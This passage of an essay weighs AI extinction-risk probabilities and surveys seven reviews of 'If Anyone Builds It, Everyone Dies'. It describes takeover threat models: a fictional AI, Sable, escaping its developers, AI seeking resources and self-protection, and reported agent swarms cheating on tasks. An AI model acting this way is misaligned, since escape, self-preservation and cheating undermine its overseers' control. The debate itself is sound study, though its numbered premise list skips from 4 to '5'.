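### Tiny probabilities of vast harms

If high stakes can justify action on a small probability, a big enough disaster might seem to justify anything. Yudkowsky himself named this problem "Pascal's mugging". For example, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic to kill a trillion trillion people if you refuse. You are almost certain he is lying, but if you just multiply the deaths by the probability, you should probably hand over the wallet. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the multiplication, although philosophers disagree about what.

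Whether AI risk resembles this case depends on the probability. If an AI catastrophe killed all 8 billion people now alive, which is the upper limit, Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002 per cent would imply 1,600 deaths on average, fewer than die on the roads every day. Anyone who accepted his figure and still made AI a leading priority would have to rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and the worry would apply in full. The superforecasters' 1 per cent would imply 80 million deaths and Carlsmith's original 5 per cent would imply 400 million, enough to make AI a leading priority without counting future people.

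There is no exact threshold, but for a danger to everyone alive, the worry loses its force once the probability reaches around 1 per cent. Below about one in a million, the worry is very strong unless the figure comes from good data. Airlines reasonably guard against accidents that happen less than once in a million flights, because they have records of many millions of flights. A one-in-a-million estimate for AI is not based on any such record and could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Between one in a million and 1 per cent, the quality of the evidence matters as much as the number.

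Alexander thinks it is hard to give the steps reasonable probabilities without getting at least a 5 to 10 per cent chance of "the full nightmare scenario" within a decade. The superforecasters managed to reach a lower figure, so his argument can't rest only on how hard it is to be confident. But even their figure is far too high for the comparison with the mugger to hold.

The worry can return when someone asks what their own contribution would achieve. A risk of 5 per cent is not tiny, but one person's donation might reduce it by only one in a billion. The case for donating would then depend on a very small and very uncertain number. The worry applies less to a government or a leading AI company, which could change the risk by much more.

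### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its title is a conditional, so reviews of the book are a convenient test of whether critics answer a conditional claim. In his *Book Review*, Zvi Mowshowitz specifies that "it" means superintelligence and that the claim applies to building it under roughly present conditions with roughly current techniques.

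Watson's *Wenn jemand sie baut, sterben alle* outlines the reasoning, which runs roughly like this:

1. Developers grow modern AI by training it, and don't understand how the result works.
2. Training shapes how an AI behaves, but doesn't let developers choose its goals. Evolution likewise "trained" humans to pass on their genes, and they invented contraception.
3. Whatever its goals, a capable AI will have reasons to seek resources and protect itself.
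4. AI will keep getting more powerful until it surpasses us, and its pursuit of those goals will then kill us.

The title is a claim about what would happen if superintelligence were built, so the book mainly defends premise 5. Watson notes that the thesis doesn't require AI to start improving itself abruptly, because steady progress would be enough. Self-improvement does appear in the book's fictional scenario. As Alexander retells it, an AI called Sable escapes from its developers but puts off making itself fully superintelligent, because it isn't sure that its successor would share its goals. Sable therefore faces an obstacle to rapid self-improvement, at least until it solves this problem, which its developers couldn't solve.

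In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier (2025) thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on sudden progress more than they admit. They say that humanity gets only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence. Collier replies that if AI improves continuously, people can learn from failures in weaker systems and so get more than one chance. She found only two sentences in the introduction about a fast takeoff (a rapid jump from subhuman to superhuman AI), and no defence of the idea. Yudkowsky answered an earlier version of her essay by saying that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff.

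The conditional could still be true without a fast takeoff, because gradual progress could end in a system able to overpower people, and the lessons from weaker systems might not be enough to control it. But it is much harder to be nearly certain of disaster if people have had years of practice on similar systems.

The philosopher Will MacAskill accepts much of the argument about self-improvement but does not think doom is nearly certain. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says he expects AI to accelerate AI research massively. His best guess is that full automation would produce three to five years of progress in one year, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance to a much larger explosion. Yet he has put the existential risk from AI at only 1 to 10 per cent.

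### Seven reviews of the book

Putting the four test questions to seven signed reviews gives these results. The fourth question, about what to do, comes after the table.

| Reviewer | Premise disputed | Evidence offered | What would remain if the reviewer were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | The sudden jump to superintelligence, and the certainty of premise 5 | The jump in the book's story relies on an invented technique | A gradual takeover; he puts the chance of doom below 25% |
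| Barnett and colleagues | Whether the book supports premise 5 | The lack of experiments in the book | A risk of unknown size |
| Becker, as summarised by yomoyomo | Premise 5, especially an AI's desire for power | A comparison with Silicon Valley's own ambitions | Misuse by people, and machines with other harmful goals |
| Collier | The sudden jump, and the certainty of premise 5 | Predictable progress, and the behaviour of present chatbots | A real chance that AI takes over |
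| MacAskill | The certainty of premise 5 | Tests of models in many situations | A 1 to 10% risk |
| Mowshowitz | None, but he adds "probably" | None needed | Almost the whole argument |
| Shariatmadari | None; he raises failed predictions | Malthus, Y2K and Yudkowsky's 2010 date | The whole argument, as he acknowledges |

Five of the seven reviewers question what superintelligence would do, how it would arise, or how well the book supports its claim about either, so most of them respond to the conditional. None of the objections above is that superintelligence is far away. By contrast, Cal Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, which isn't a review of the book, first argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligence. That leaves open what would happen if someone did.

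Collier gives some of the best evidence. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years between the two. Modern AI learns from human writing, so its faults have been fairly human. When chatbots flatter people into dependence, for example, it is because flattery keeps users engaged. She observes that 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week and that open hostility was extremely rare.

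Yudkowsky and colleagues describe swarms of agents that worked together in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and obtain resources, which is closer to instrumental convergence than flattery is. But the agents were caught, as we would expect from Collier's account of gradual progress. The incidents therefore support her doubt about a single sudden attempt more than her reassurance about present systems.

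MacAskill argued that developers can test models in a wide variety of situations, and a commenter replied that they can't test the situations that matter. No one can safely give an AI a real opportunity to take over the world and see whether it does. Tests can still reveal bad behaviour in less dangerous situations, so they can lower the risk, but they don't justify confidence that it is gone.

Alexander mainly objects to the technique that lets Sable become much cleverer by running on more chips at once. He says nothing like it seems to exist, and that it conveniently turns a gradual story into a sudden one. This is a good criticism of the scenario, but the scenario is only one example of how disaster could happen. Alexander himself thinks a duller version, in which companies hand control of the economy to AI because it is profitable, is more believable.

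Reviewers disagree most about what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty to halt AI progress, with international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024. Collier says their proposal depends on the assumption that a single AI will become dangerous suddenly, because people who expect continuous progress can do useful safety work on present systems. MacAskill favours many smaller measures, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion, and argues that calls for a halt distract from them. His evidence is anecdotal, a single conversation with a person who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety but refused to consider it because they thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI.

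Defenders sometimes misread their critics too. The post MacAskill was answering had presented him as more or less asking governments to sit back and let superintelligence happen. He replied that he doesn't think this, and the post's author later admitted being overconfident in that reading. A reader could also easily misread Buck Shlegeris's position in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. The book didn't persuade him because it leaves out counterarguments he considers crucial, but he would happily recommend it to the public.

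These seven reviews are not a random sample. Alexander, Collier, MacAskill and Mowshowitz all worried about AI before they read the book, and people who have followed a debate for years are more likely to know which premise they reject. A sample of newspaper reviews might contain more remarks about prophets and fan fiction. The table shows that some of the better-informed critics answer the conditional, but not what share of all critics do.
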